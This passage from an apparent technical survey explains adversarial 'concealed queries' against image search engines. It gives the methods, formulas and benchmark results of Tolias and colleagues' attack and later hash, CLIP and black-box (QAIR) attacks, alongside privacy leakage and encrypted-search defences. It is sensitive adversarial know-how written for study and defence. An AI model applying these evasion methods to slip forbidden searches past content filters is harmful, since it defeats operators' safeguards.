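If the user does not know the pooling method, the attack can match the entire grid (the paper's "activation tensor"). M is then the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in the two grids. Identical grids give identical descriptors under any pooling method, including methods that treat each part of the picture separately. But the grid also records where each pattern occurs, so the altered flower needs tower-like patterns in the same places as the tower. This can make parts of the tower visible in the flower, so this version needs a λ above 0 to suppress them.

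The activation histogram is a compromise that counts how often each strength of each pattern occurs in the picture, regardless of position. Tolias and colleagues use 21 evenly spaced levels, from 0 up to the strongest value in the target's grid. M is the distance between the two pictures' counts, averaged over all patterns. Ordinary counts would give no gradient, because a value that moves slightly usually stays at the same level. Each value therefore contributes to several neighbouring levels, with weights that shrink smoothly with distance.

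The table compares the three versions for a 1024 × 768-pixel picture on ResNet18, whose grid has 32 × 24 positions. For each version, the user also needs the network and the size at which the system processes pictures.

| What the attack matches | Numbers to match | What else the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 512 | The pooling method |
| Activation histogram | 10,752 | That the pooling method ignores position |
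| Activation tensor | 393,216 | Nothing |

### Why a histogram is enough for most pooling methods

Suppose the grid has only four positions, and consider the strengths of a single pattern.

| | Tower | Altered flower |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Bottom row | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 |

The layouts differ, but both contain 0.9 once, 0.5 once and 0.1 twice, so they have the same histogram. Any pooling method that ignores position gives the same result for both. Max pooling gives 0.9 and average pooling gives 0.4. Generalised-mean pooling, which cubes the values, averages them and takes the cube root, gives 0.60. Because the histograms match, the histogram version of M is 0, while the tensor version is (0.8² + 0² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.24. An attack using the tensor version would keep changing the flower even though its descriptor already matches the target's.

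Matching only the average and the maximum would be a weaker condition. A map with the values 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same average and maximum as the tower's map but a different generalised mean, 0.58. A user who guessed the wrong pooling methods could therefore match the values for all of those methods but not the value for the method the system uses.

Regional pooling does take position into account, so matching histograms do not guarantee matching descriptors. A simple version could take the maximum of each row and add the two maxima, which gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the tower but 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 for the flower.

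### When the search engine resizes the picture

Resizing can defeat a concealed query, as it did PIRE, and a user may not know what size the search system uses. The attack therefore optimises over several sizes at once:

L(x) = average of M(xₛ, tₛ) over the sizes s + λ · D(x, c),

where xₛ and tₛ are the altered flower and the tower shrunk to size s. The distortion still refers to the full-size picture, because that is what a person at the search company would see.

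The attack may fail even if the attacker correctly guesses the size to which the system resizes images. Tolias and colleagues found that different implementations of bilinear interpolation, a common resizing method, produced different descriptors. They traced the differences to fine detail in the image, which adversarial changes tend to add.

Their remedy is to blur both pictures slightly before each shrinking step. This averages away very fine changes, leaving the attack to rely on coarser ones that survive different kinds of resizing. The width of the blur in pixels is 0.3 times the ratio of the original size to the new one. For a picture 1,024 pixels long, that is 0.6 when the new size is 512 and about 1 when it is 300. The blur is used only while the attack is running, and the user submits the altered flower without it.

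### How the team tested it

Tolias and colleagues used four standard benchmarks:

- Revisited Oxford and Revisited Paris, the corrected versions of the landmark collections from earlier sections, with all 70 queries each. The score counts both the easy and the hard matches.
- Holidays, which groups personal photographs by scene, with the first 50 queries.
- Copydays, which tests whether a search finds edited copies of a photograph, also with the first 50 queries.

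Each query served as a hidden target, and the carrier was the same flower unless otherwise stated. All pictures were resized to 1,024 pixels on the longer side. After each attack, the cosine similarity between the descriptors of the altered flower and the target was measured, and the mAP from searching with each picture was compared.

The networks were AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, which date from 2012 to 2015 and were trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The team did not fine-tune them for retrieval, which is why ordinary queries score modestly on the landmark collections. On Paris, for example, AlexNet reaches an mAP of only 41.3.

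The released code, the Visual Recognition Group's *Targeted mismatch adversarial attack (TMA)* (2019), saves each altered flower image as a PNG file before testing it. The changes therefore survived rounding to whole colour values, but the test did not include JPEG compression. The code runs the experiments on Oxford and Paris but, according to its comments, does not yet support Holidays and Copydays, so an assessor can use it to repeat only half of the benchmark results.

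### Results with a known network

When the user knows the network, a concealed query works almost as well as the hidden photograph. The next table shows attacks on AlexNet at the original image size, with the Paris queries as targets. Each row is a pooling method the search system might use, and the last four columns give the mAP points lost.

| Pooling in the search system | mAP, target | Matching one descriptor (GeM) | Matching three descriptors | Matching histograms | Matching tensors |
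|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised mean (GeM) | 41.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 37.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 32.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Regional maximum | 44.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum | 38.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Matching a single descriptor is risky because the system might pool by summing, in which case the score falls by 13%. Matching the generalised mean, maximum and sum together avoids this. It did as well as the histogram version or better on four of the five pooling methods, including the regional one, which it had not optimised. The histogram's advantage over guessing a few pooling methods is therefore smaller than expected from the theory, at least on this network.

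The attack also worked on the other benchmarks when it matched histograms over many sizes. On AlexNet with GeM pooling, the score fell by 0.4 points on Copydays and rose by 0.2 on both Oxford and Holidays. The descriptors of the flower and the photograph differ slightly, so a few results change rank, which sometimes improves the score. The small gains therefore do not mean that the flower is a better query.

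Whitening, a fixed transformation that many systems apply after pooling, makes the attack less reliable. Tolias and colleagues left it out when computing the concealed queries and added it only to the search system. The Paris queries then lost 0.2 points when pictures stayed at their original size. When the system also shrank pictures to 768 pixels, they lost 5.1 points, compared with 0.8 without whitening. The paper describes the overall effect as a slight reduction, but 5.1 points is more than a tenth of the score.

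### Results at an unknown size

The attack on several sizes used 15 of them, from 300 to 950 pixels in steps of 50, plus 1,024. The Visual Recognition Group's code lists them all. Neither 512 nor 768 is on the list, so the tests at those sizes show what happens when the search engine uses a size the user did not include. The table gives the mAP points lost on ResNet18 with the Paris queries.

| Size in the search system | mAP, target | Descriptor, with blur | Histogram, without blur | Histogram, with blur |
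|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (included) | 46.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 768 (not included) | 48.0 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 512 (not included) | 49.7 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 11.9 |

At 512 pixels, the histogram attack loses 20.7 points (42% of the score) without blur and 11.9 points (24%) with it. These losses are surprisingly large, given that the attack had optimised for 500 pixels. A user who knows the exact size should therefore include it rather than rely on a dense list of guesses.

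Blurring helped at 512 pixels on all four benchmarks, reducing the loss on Holidays from 17.1 points to about 5. It did not always help at larger sizes; on Oxford at 768 pixels, the loss rose from 3.7 points to 5.3. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the benchmarks have only 50 or 70 queries. For example, smaller sizes are generally harder, but the blurred descriptor attack lost 4.4 points on Holidays at 768 pixels and only 0.6 at 512.

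Tolias and colleagues also tested AlexNet at image sizes between 250 and 1,024 pixels. Optimising for several sizes clearly worked better than optimising for one. Making more of the 15 sizes small greatly improved results for very small images but worsened them for larger ones.

### How much distortion to allow

Raising λ keeps the flower cleaner but weakens the match. The team measured this on AlexNet with the Paris queries, using the histogram version with blur.

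| λ | Average similarity to the target | Average distortion | Typical change per colour value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0177 | 20–34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0083 | 13–23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.0026 | 8–13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.0008 | 4–7 |

The last column converts the distortion into brightness levels. It gives a range because the paper divides the total squared change by the number of colour values, while the released code divides it by the number of pixels, each of which has three. Either way, the typical change at λ = 0 is at least 20 levels, while most attacks in earlier sections allowed no value to change by more than 2 to 16.

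A λ of 0.1 looks like a good trade-off, since it halves the distortion and barely reduces the similarity. A λ of 10 probably makes the query useless for finding a particular picture. The paper gives no retrieval scores for this test, but simple geometry gives the margin for error at each similarity.

If the index contains an exact copy of the target image, the copy has the same descriptor as the target, so its similarity to the concealed query is also s. Another image can outrank the copy only if it is more similar to the query. By the triangle inequality for angles, that image's similarity to the target must be at least 2s² − 1. This minimum is 0.96 at s = 0.990, so only a near-duplicate could outrank the copy, but it drops to 0.18 at s = 0.767, where many unrelated images could outrank it.

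### Failure on a network the user does not have

The attack failed most when the search system used a network that had played no part in building the query. Tolias and colleagues altered flower images to match the target's histograms on AlexNet and ResNet18 at the same time, then searched with them on VGG16. Each cell shows the target's mAP followed by the concealed query's.

| Benchmark | AlexNet (used in the attack) | ResNet18 (used in the attack) | VGG16 (not used) |
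|---|---|---|---|
| Revisited Oxford | 26.9 → 24.6 | 22.0 → 20.9 | 38.1 → 3.2 |
| Revisited Paris | 41.3 → 35.8 | 45.0 → 44.2 | 54.0 → 6.6 |
| Holidays | 81.5 → 78.4 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 85.7 → 13.1 |
| Copydays | 80.4 → 75.5 | 67.0 → 66.2 | 80.0 → 7.1 |

On the Paris dataset, the score on VGG16 fell from 54.0 to 6.6. The results table has no score for the unaltered flower, so it is unclear whether the alteration helped at all. The three networks were trained on the same images, which should have made transfer between them easier than transfer to a company's private model.

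Tolias and colleagues conclude that transfer is harder in retrieval than in classification. One likely reason is that an attack on a classifier succeeds if the image lands anywhere in the target class's region, while a concealed query has to land close to one particular descriptor.

If a concealed query finds no copy of an image, the people this method is meant to help still can't be sure that none exists. Suppose a photographer uses a query that looks like a flower to check whether anyone has copied a picture of a tower, and no copy appears. If the results show flowers, the attack has failed. If they show towers, it has at least partly worked, but a copy may still be in the index, too far down the list for the photographer to see.

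The photographer could test this with a second concealed query, using the same flower and settings to hide a public photograph that an ordinary search on the same engine finds. If the concealed query does not find that photograph, the failure to find a copy of the private picture is no evidence about whether it is online. If it does find the photograph, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the method would work for the private picture, because the attack may work better for some targets than for others.

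### Computing time

A concealed query takes seconds or about a minute to compute on one graphics card, a Tesla P100 from 2016. These are averages per target on Holidays:

| Network | What the attack matches | Sizes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Descriptor | 1 | 1.9 |
| AlexNet | Tensor, with blur | 8 | 68.4 |
| ResNet18 | Descriptor | 1 | 3.9 |
| ResNet18 | Histogram, with blur | 15 | 40.6 |

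The tensor version is slow partly because it needs 1,000 rounds instead of 100. Optimising for more sizes also adds time, because the network processes the picture once per size in every round. Even the slowest version is fast enough for someone checking a few private photographs, but the time would matter more to a service that concealed every user's searches.

### Later work on hash codes

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have tested whether a query can conceal one particular photograph from a hash-based or vision-language search system. Researchers have used similar computations for other purposes, and some of their results are relevant to this question.

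If a retrieval system compares images by hash code, the attacker can stop altering a concealed query once every bit of its code matches the target's. The two pictures then return identical results, however much their descriptors differed before the system converted them to bits. Xiao and Wang studied targeted attacks on such systems in 2021, but their attacker wanted to plant images in the index and aimed for a category rather than a single picture.

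*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison. Its scenario is again commercial, with merchants sabotaging competitors' product searches. One of the older attacks it tests, P2P from 2020, moves a picture towards the hash code of a single chosen image, which is also what building a concealed query requires.

DiffHash redraws the carrier image using Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It converts the image into the generator's internal representation, adjusts that representation over 30 rounds, and turns it back into a picture. A language model writes a description of the target, and a small network translates the description into a hash code that guides the adjustments. Text leaves out most of what distinguishes one photograph of a tower from another, so this approach suits categories better than particular pictures.

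The table shows white-box results with 64-bit codes. The score is the mAP over the first 5,000 retrieved images, and an image counts as correct if it shares at least one label with the target.

| Collection | Unaltered carrier | P2P | DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 25.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 |
| Flickr-25K | 42.8 | 52.4 | 61.3 |
| MS-COCO | 20.2 | 28.9 | 61.5 |

The unaltered carriers already score well above zero because many of these pictures share a label by chance. P2P improved on them only modestly, which suggests that matching one image's code is difficult. But these tests limited the change to 8/255, and a concealed query needs no such limit. The scores also don't measure whether a concealed query would find a particular photograph, because any picture with a matching label counts. The comparison has no score for searching with the unaltered target, which Tolias and colleagues used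 as the benchmark for their attack.

### Later work on vision-language encoders

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence for systems built on encoders such as CLIP, in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They attacked encoders that place pictures, text and sounds in a shared descriptor space. Their white-box attack minimises 1 minus the cosine similarity to a chosen target, the same formula that Tolias and colleagues use to match a descriptor. The target can be a sentence or a sound, so a user could in principle conceal a search for something they have no picture of.

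With full access to the encoder, more than 99% of the attacks made a classifier choose the target label. The altered pictures were also closer to their targets than genuine matches between different kinds of data normally are. Pictures computed on OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, succeeded on two other encoders in 100% and 90% of cases. These rates can't be compared directly with the failure on VGG16, because ImageBind, the encoder with the 100% rate, started its training from CLIP's own image network, and because choosing the right label from a list is easier than reproducing the ranking of a hidden photograph. On Amazon's private Titan encoder, the success rate was 42%, and the attacker had to query the encoder while computing the change.

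*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested commercial search engines. The researchers used CLIP to compute an alteration that makes pictures look like hens to a neural network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and submitted 100 altered pictures to each service by hand. Google returned hens or related things for 53% of them, JD for 79%, Taobao for 68% and Baidu for 84%. An altered picture of a monkey can therefore work as a concealed search for hens on a system whose model is unknown, but it would not help someone find copies of a particular photograph of a hen.

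*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) takes concealment further by using an almost empty image as the query. The attack starts with a white square of 224 × 224 pixels and tries up to 50,000 changes to individual colour values, about a third of the values in the picture. The experiments use CLIP and DINOv3, and each attack tries to make its target rank first among 1,000 candidates. The targets are class names, averaged captions and averages of many pictures of a class, so this study also does not test a search for a single hidden photograph.

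The basic descriptor attack should work on current encoders when the user has the same model. A public encoder also leaves less to guess, because its input size and pooling method are known. The histogram version loses its guarantee on these encoders. In CLIP's vision transformers, the descriptor comes from an extra element that gathers information from all the patches, so two pictures with the same histograms can still have different descriptors.

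No one has tested whether a concealed query can find a particular photograph through a private modern encoder. A direct test would repeat the 2019 experiment with hidden photographs as targets, using one public encoder for the attack and a different one for the search. The results should include how often an exact copy of the hidden photograph ranks first, as well as mAP.

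## What a concealed query still reveals to the search provider

A concealed query can hide a private picture from someone who looks through the uploads, but it does not hide the subject from the search engine. If a user uploads the altered flower from the previous section, the engine computes a descriptor close to the tower's and returns photographs of the tower. It can also record which ones the user opens. The upload looks like a grainy flower, but an employee who also checks the results can tell that the user was looking for the tower.

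A concealed query is meant to return the same results as an open search, so the better the attack works, the more clearly the results reveal the subject. Tolias and colleagues note at the start of their paper that search engines record queries and clicks, but they tested only whether the altered picture reveals the target, not whether the results do. No later study appears to address this gap.

| Who examines the search | What they have | What they learn |
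|---|---|---|
| An employee browsing uploads | The altered flower | That someone uploaded a noisy picture of a flower |
| An operator running a filter with a different model | The altered flower | Probably nothing about the tower |
| An operator running a filter on the search model's own descriptor | A descriptor close to the tower's | That the search is for the tower |
| Anyone with the results or clicks | Photographs of the tower | That the search is for the tower |

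If the index holds no copy of the private photograph, the provider learns that the user is interested in the tower but doesn't receive the photograph itself, which might also show a child's face. If the index does hold a copy, the provider already has the picture, and the search suggests that this user is looking for it. Someone checking whether an intimate picture has leaked may care most about keeping that search private.

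Search results can reveal a topic even to a server that cannot read them. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied encrypted search systems in which the server sees only the identification numbers of the records it returns. Records that often appear in the same results are probably about the same topic. The paper's attack scores each pair of records by dividing the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned either, then uses the scores to sort the records into groups. An attacker who knew the topics of 1% of the records could identify the topics of 84%, 65%, 47% and 28% of the records in four collections of text and images. In a collection of news articles with four topics, an attacker who knew only how common each topic was identified the topic of 68% of the queries. A search provider that receives a concealed query does not need to infer topics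 this way, because it can look at the pictures it returns.

A user could try to hide the real search among concealed queries for unrelated pictures. In *Wally*, Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024) review older private search systems that similarly mixed in fake queries. They conclude that this protection fails if the provider knows how the system works or has background information about the user.

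### Rebuilding the hidden picture

Tolias and colleagues tested whether the tower could be recovered from the network's output. They took the grid of pattern strengths that the network computes for the altered flower and searched for a picture that would produce the same grid. The rebuilt picture showed the tower when the attack had matched the tower's entire grid (the tensor version), but not when it had matched only the histograms or the descriptor. With the tensor version, the rebuilt picture looked less like the tower when the reconstruction used different image sizes from the attack. The researchers illustrate the test with a single pair of pictures.

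The tensor version fails because it also copies the tower's layout. That is a good reason to prefer the histogram version, but the test covers only reconstruction from the grid. A provider could start from the pooled descriptor instead. If the flower and the tower have the same descriptor, a program that rebuilds pictures from descriptors alone will produce the same output for both, so altering the flower gives no protection against it. The risk then depends on how much of a picture a descriptor preserves, and recent evidence on this varies by model:

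- **DINOv2.** *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) reports that a reconstruction from the model's overall descriptor shows textures and the general subject but not the layout. A reconstructed dog is recognisable, but its pose and position are lost.
- **CLIP.** Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image and adjusted it until its descriptor matched that of a chosen picture. With ordinary CLIP, the result was unreadable. With versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks, it showed the original's subject, colours and structure, and even small details such as text.
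- **Face recognition models.** *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to rebuild faces from their descriptors. Anyone who conceals a portrait should therefore assume that the provider could recover a likeness.

Croce and colleagues got unreadable results from ordinary CLIP, but this is weak evidence of safety because they used no image generator. *TrustCLIP* (2026) warns that a diffusion model can rebuild a revealing picture even from descriptors that pass a common privacy test, in which a classifier tries to guess sensitive attributes.

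The result for hardened CLIP also suggests that concealed queries may not work well on hardened models. If altering a grey image to match a tower's descriptor makes it look like the tower, altering a picture of a flower in the same way may do so too. The user would then have to choose between a query that visibly shows the tower and one that retrieves no images of it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

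Some systems also compute a local descriptor for each of many small areas of a picture. Withholding the positions of these descriptors is not enough to protect the picture. In *DescOver*, Kocour, Sattler and colleagues (2026) trained a network to work out the positions from the descriptors alone, which is possible because neighbouring areas overlap and their descriptors share content. In pictures 512 pixels long, the network typically placed the descriptors of one widely used model within 4 pixels of their true positions, about the distance between neighbouring points. A second network then rebuilt recognisable objects, faces and some document text.

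This result does not carry over directly to the histogram attack, because a local descriptor records the strengths of all the patterns in one area together. The histogram version matches the counts for each pattern separately, so it does not preserve which strengths occurred in the same place. The result still shows that a system should not count as private merely because it discards positions.

A provider may not need to rebuild the picture at all. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, imagine an attacker who has obtained descriptors but cannot use the model that produced them. The attacker first finds a matrix W that converts these descriptors into those of a familiar model, by minimising

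‖A − V W‖²,

where the rows of V and A are the two models' descriptors of the same sample pictures. The attacker then looks up words and phrases whose descriptors are close to the converted one and asks a language model to turn them into a caption.

The method worked on descriptors from CLIP and from commercial models by Google and Cohere. It rarely found the exact phrases, with F1 scores below 0.25. When Chen and colleagues also accepted phrases with similar meanings, scores rose as high as 0.8, measured against the phrases that the attacker's own model finds for the same picture. A search provider can skip the conversion because it has the original model. If a concealed query matches the tower's descriptor, the resulting caption should describe the tower.

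### Reading a stored query with another model

A provider that keeps an uploaded picture may later process it with a different model. Concealed queries largely failed on a network that was not used to make them, so a model that differs enough from the original will probably not match the stored flower picture to the tower it was made to retrieve.

A new model can therefore expose a protected portrait in an index, which has to mislead every future model, but a stored concealed query stops pointing to the tower once the new model no longer responds to the alteration. This could happen quickly. *QAIR* (2021), which describes attacks on Bing Visual Search, notes that Microsoft updates the engine often and that some altered pictures may stop working after a few days.

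This is not reliable, because a provider can keep the old model or the results of the original search. The new model may also resemble the old one closely enough for the alteration to carry over, as it did between CLIP and some other encoders. If the original model is public, anyone who obtains the stored upload can try it on a few popular encoders to see whether one of them places the flower among towers.

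Disagreement between models can also expose a concealed query. A picture that one model places among flowers and another among towers is suspicious, even if the provider can't tell which the user intended. Forensic tools may reveal more. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) describes a method that estimates the original picture and the perturbation from an altered picture, then uses them to infer what the attacker wanted. The paper covers small changes made to mislead classifiers, so the method's accuracy on concealed queries is unknown.

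### Checking the results as well as the upload

A filter that examines only the uploaded image may miss a forbidden search if the query is concealed. But a successful concealed query returns much the same pictures as the unconcealed query would, so a filter on the results can still catch it. This is an inference from how the attack works, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

Checking the results has two practical advantages over checking the upload. The searcher controls the upload but usually not the pictures in the index. The operator can also label the indexed pictures in advance, using several models and human reviewers for difficult cases, whereas an upload needs a decision almost immediately.

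The check can be no more accurate than those labels, and it is less reliable where outsiders can add altered pictures to the index. It also needs a threshold, because an innocent search may return one or two sensitive pictures among 50 results. The operator might withhold those pictures and treat the search itself as suspicious only if most of the results are sensitive.

The search provider cannot tell a user's motive from the results of a concealed query. A victim checking whether an intimate picture has leaked may get the same results as someone looking for such pictures. Withholding the pictures and offering a way to report them would help the victim more than automatically suspending their account.

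### Encrypted photo collections

A concealed query works without the provider's cooperation. Private search systems can hide the descriptor and sometimes the results, but the provider has to build and run them.

The earliest of these systems protect people who store their own photographs with a cloud company. *Cloud-based Privacy Preserving Image Storage, Sharing and Search* (2014) described a design that hides both the query and its result from the company. *Privacy-Preserving Content-Based Image Retrieval in the Cloud* (Ferreira, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2014) described one that needs less computation and encrypts texture and colour differently. Texture is encrypted differently each time, so the company learns nothing by comparing encrypted textures. The same colour always produces the same code, which lets the company search by colour without decrypting anything.

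This hides the contents of the pictures from the cloud's administrators, even if they read everything on the servers, provided they run the software correctly. The main drawback is that users can search only by overall colour. Administrators can still see which images the server returns and whether a query repeats an earlier one. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that such traces can expose a great deal in a system that runs for years, and Zhang and colleagues' attack on newer systems exploits one of these traces.

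Homomorphic encryption is more powerful because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't read. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, used it to search 1.39 billion CLIP descriptors. The search narrows down in stages:

1. The user's device encrypts the query's descriptor and sends it to the server.
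2. The server compares it with the centres of about 1,000 groups of images and returns encrypted scores.
3. The device decrypts the scores and asks for the best 16 groups.
4. The server and the device repeat this with smaller groups inside those 16, and then with individual images.

Each search covers about 65,000 to 110,000 items instead of the whole collection. In the more accurate configuration, the server took about 6 seconds per query on one graphics card, and the right image was among the first ten results for 90% of queries. The 6 seconds don't include decryption on the device or time spent on the network connection.

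Storage is the larger burden. Isozaki and colleagues calculate that the encrypted collection would take up at least 71 terabytes, compared with about 2.8 terabytes for the same descriptors unencrypted at four bytes per number. Their prototype avoided this by encrypting images only when a search used them, which left the stored collection readable.

The server never sees the query or the scores, but it sees which groups the device asks for. An observer could use these requests alone to reconstruct 72% of the map of which large groups are neighbours. Adding random decoy groups to each request did not solve the problem, because only the real groups recur when a user repeats a query. Using the same decoys every time reduced the figure to about 2%.

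In both the 2014 colour-search system and this one, the people searching hold keys to the collection. That suits a company or family with a private archive, but not a stranger searching the web.

### Deliberately coarse codes

Someone who only wants to check whether a picture is on a list can reveal less than a full descriptor. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (Hua, Namavari and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check for encrypted messaging apps, designed to let users find out whether a picture they received is known disinformation.

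Many existing services ask for the picture itself or its full hash. A hash does not contain the picture, but the service can compare it with the hashes of known pictures and identify a match with near certainty. Hua and colleagues instead send a few bits of the hash, some of them wrong:

1. The user's device computes a PDQHash, a 256-bit code that summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in the picture.
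2. It picks some of the 256 positions at random and flips each chosen bit with a fixed probability.
3. It sends the server the chosen positions and the resulting bits.
4. The server returns the hashes of all the listed pictures that roughly agree at those positions.
5. The device compares its own full hash with the returned ones, so only the user learns whether there is a match.

In tests on social media pictures, the server returned 9.3% of the list on average, and this part contained at least 95% of the true matches. When the server tried to confirm that a user had a specific picture, more than half of its claimed matches were wrong. A check against 8.4 million pictures took less than half a second, but returning 9.3% of such a list would mean sending about 780,000 hashes, or 25 megabytes. The user also learns those hashes, which may be unacceptable if the list is confidential.

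The privacy result covers a single query on the data tested. Hua and colleagues warn that a server can average out the errors if it recognises repeated queries for the same picture. If each reported bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over three reports of that bit is wrong about 3% of the time.

This approach works well for finding copies but not for finding different photographs of the same tower, because PDQHash matches resized or slightly edited copies without identifying what a picture shows.

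### Apple's Enhanced Visual Search

Apple runs a private image search for a narrower purpose. Its Enhanced Visual Search recognises landmarks in a user's photographs so that the user can later find the photographs by the landmark's name. According to Kun, who has collected public reactions to the feature, Apple released it in October 2024 and turned it on by default.

According to Apple, a model on the device looks for a part of the photograph that may show a landmark and computes its descriptor, storing each number in 8 bits to save space. Apple has divided its landmark index into groups, and the device uses a stored list of their centres to choose the group closest to the descriptor. It then sends Apple the encrypted descriptor and the group's number. The server compares the encrypted descriptor with the landmarks in that group and returns encrypted scores and the landmarks' details. The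 device decrypts the scores, uses them with other information such as location to choose the best match, and adds the landmark's name to the photograph.

Unlike a concealed query, Apple's Enhanced Visual Search hides the results as well as the picture. The decryption keys never leave the device, and Apple has no click to record. According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the company does not store the request after returning the results and cannot link it to the user's account. Users can turn the feature off.

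The weak point is the group number, which Apple's server has to read. Landmarks in the same group look alike, so the number reveals something about the photograph. *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) explains how the system protects it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, devices send their requests at random times, and each device adds fake requests for random groups.

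Together, these measures provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the server can learn about any one user. Apple sets the parameter ε to 0.8, which means that adding or removing one user's photo library can change the probability of anything the server observes by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2. A second parameter, δ, is the small margin by which the guarantee can fail. It is one in a million according to Apple's article and one in a billion according to Rishi and Mughees.

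The guarantee also depends on two assumptions made by Asi and colleagues, who developed the underlying protocol at Apple. The first is that the relay operator and Apple do not share their records. If they did, Apple could link the group numbers to individual devices, although the descriptors would remain encrypted. The second is that most devices send their fake requests. If 10% did not, the others could restore the guarantee by sending 11% more fake requests.

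The system is efficient only with many simultaneous users. In a batch of 500,000 queries, each device needs to send only one or two fake queries for each real one, but with fewer users it has to send more. In a test on 3.2 million text entries with 10,000 processor cores, Rishi and Mughees report more than 25,000 queries per second and 0.56 megabytes of data per query. Tiptoe, an earlier system that reveals no group number and therefore searches the entire collection each time, handled 909 queries per second and used 17.4 megabytes per query.

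Devices also send requests at random times, which delays the results. The delay is acceptable for labelling photographs in the background, but less so for someone expecting immediate results. Because the feature searches only Apple's list of landmarks, it can identify a particular tower in a photograph but can't detect whether anyone has posted a copy of the photograph online.

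## Attacking a search engine whose model is unknown

An attacker who can't see a search engine's model can't compute its gradients, but can alter a picture using a surrogate model and rely on the change transferring to the engine's model. This requires no contact with the engine. The attacker can also submit altered pictures to the engine and use the results to choose the next change. Some attacks combine the two methods, using a surrogate to choose a direction for the change and the engine's results to correct it.

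An attacker learns more from each query if the engine displays a similarity score beside each result, because even a tiny change in the picture visibly changes the score. A ranked list without scores often stays the same after a small change, in which case the attacker learns nothing from that query.

### Using the results as feedback

*QAIR* describes an untargeted attack that needs only the ranked list. It succeeds if the first K results for the altered picture have no image in common with the first K results for the original:

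R(x) ∩ R(x + δ) = ∅, with no value in δ larger than ε,

where R(x) is the set of the first K results for picture x and δ is the perturbation. The attacker can check this without knowing which results are relevant.

The goal doesn't measure partial progress, so QAIR replaces it with a loss that falls gradually. Each rank i from 1 to K has a weight proportional to 2^(K−i) − 1. For K = 3, this gives 3, 1 and 0, which become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 when divided by their sum. To compute the loss, the attack takes each original result that still appears in the new list, multiplies the weight of its old rank by the weight of its new rank, and adds up the products.

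Suppose the original search returned the images A, B and C, in that order, and that X, Y and Z are other images.

| New results | Loss | Overlap with the original results |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 | All three |
| A, X, Y | 0.75² = 0.5625 | One |
| C, B, A | 0.25² = 0.0625 | All three |
| C, X, Y | 0 | One |
| X, Y, Z | 0 | None |

The loss falls as the attack pushes A down the list, even before A disappears from it. But the loss can reach zero while A is still in the list, as in the fourth row, because the last of the K results has no weight. In the main tests, K was 16, and the top result carried half of the total weight.

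The attack then runs a loop:

1. Compute a promising direction on a surrogate model, by moving the picture's descriptor away from those of the original results.
2. Submit the picture with a trial step in that direction and calculate the loss from the new results.
3. If the loss fell, change the picture in that direction. If it rose, go the opposite way. If it stayed the same, double the trial step for the next round.
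4. Clip the changes to the perturbation budget, and repeat until the lists have no overlap or the attacker has used 200 queries.

This kind of feedback suits an untargeted attack because the original results are listed from the start, and the attacker can watch them disappear. In a targeted attack, every query looks equally unsuccessful until the first target image appears in the list. An attacker can avoid this by starting with the target picture and gradually making it look like the carrier, while checking that it still returns the right results. Attacks of this type on classifiers usually need thousands of queries.

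### Training a surrogate on the results

A ranked list also contains information about the model that produced it. If image A ranks above image B for some query, the model scored A as closer to the query than B. An attacker can collect many such comparisons and train a surrogate to reproduce them.

Li and colleagues used this idea, which they call ranking distillation, to adapt their universal perturbation to networks they could not inspect, and also tried the perturbation on Google Images. According to QAIR, such methods usually need the data on which the target model was trained. QAIR avoids this by collecting its training pictures from the search engine:

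1. Submit any picture and take 10 images, evenly spaced, from the first 1,000 results.
2. Submit those 10 and take 10 images from each list.
3. Submit those 100 and take 10 images from each list again.
4. Submit the resulting 1,000 images and record their ranked lists.

This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. The attacker then trains the surrogate to place higher-ranked images closer to the query than lower-ranked ones, by at least a small margin. The attacker makes these queries only once, so for someone altering 1,000 pictures they add about one query per picture.

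The QAIR paper tests how much each part of the method contributes, using photographs of birds (CUB-200), products sold on eBay (Stanford Online Products) and clothing (In-Shop). The table gives the share of pictures for which the attack removed all of the first 16 results.

| Source of the direction | Weights in the loss | Birds | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal | 1% | 48% | 31% |
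| Public network trained on ImageNet | Equal | 32% | 81% | 78% |
| Surrogate trained on the results | Equal | 37% | 84% | 84% |
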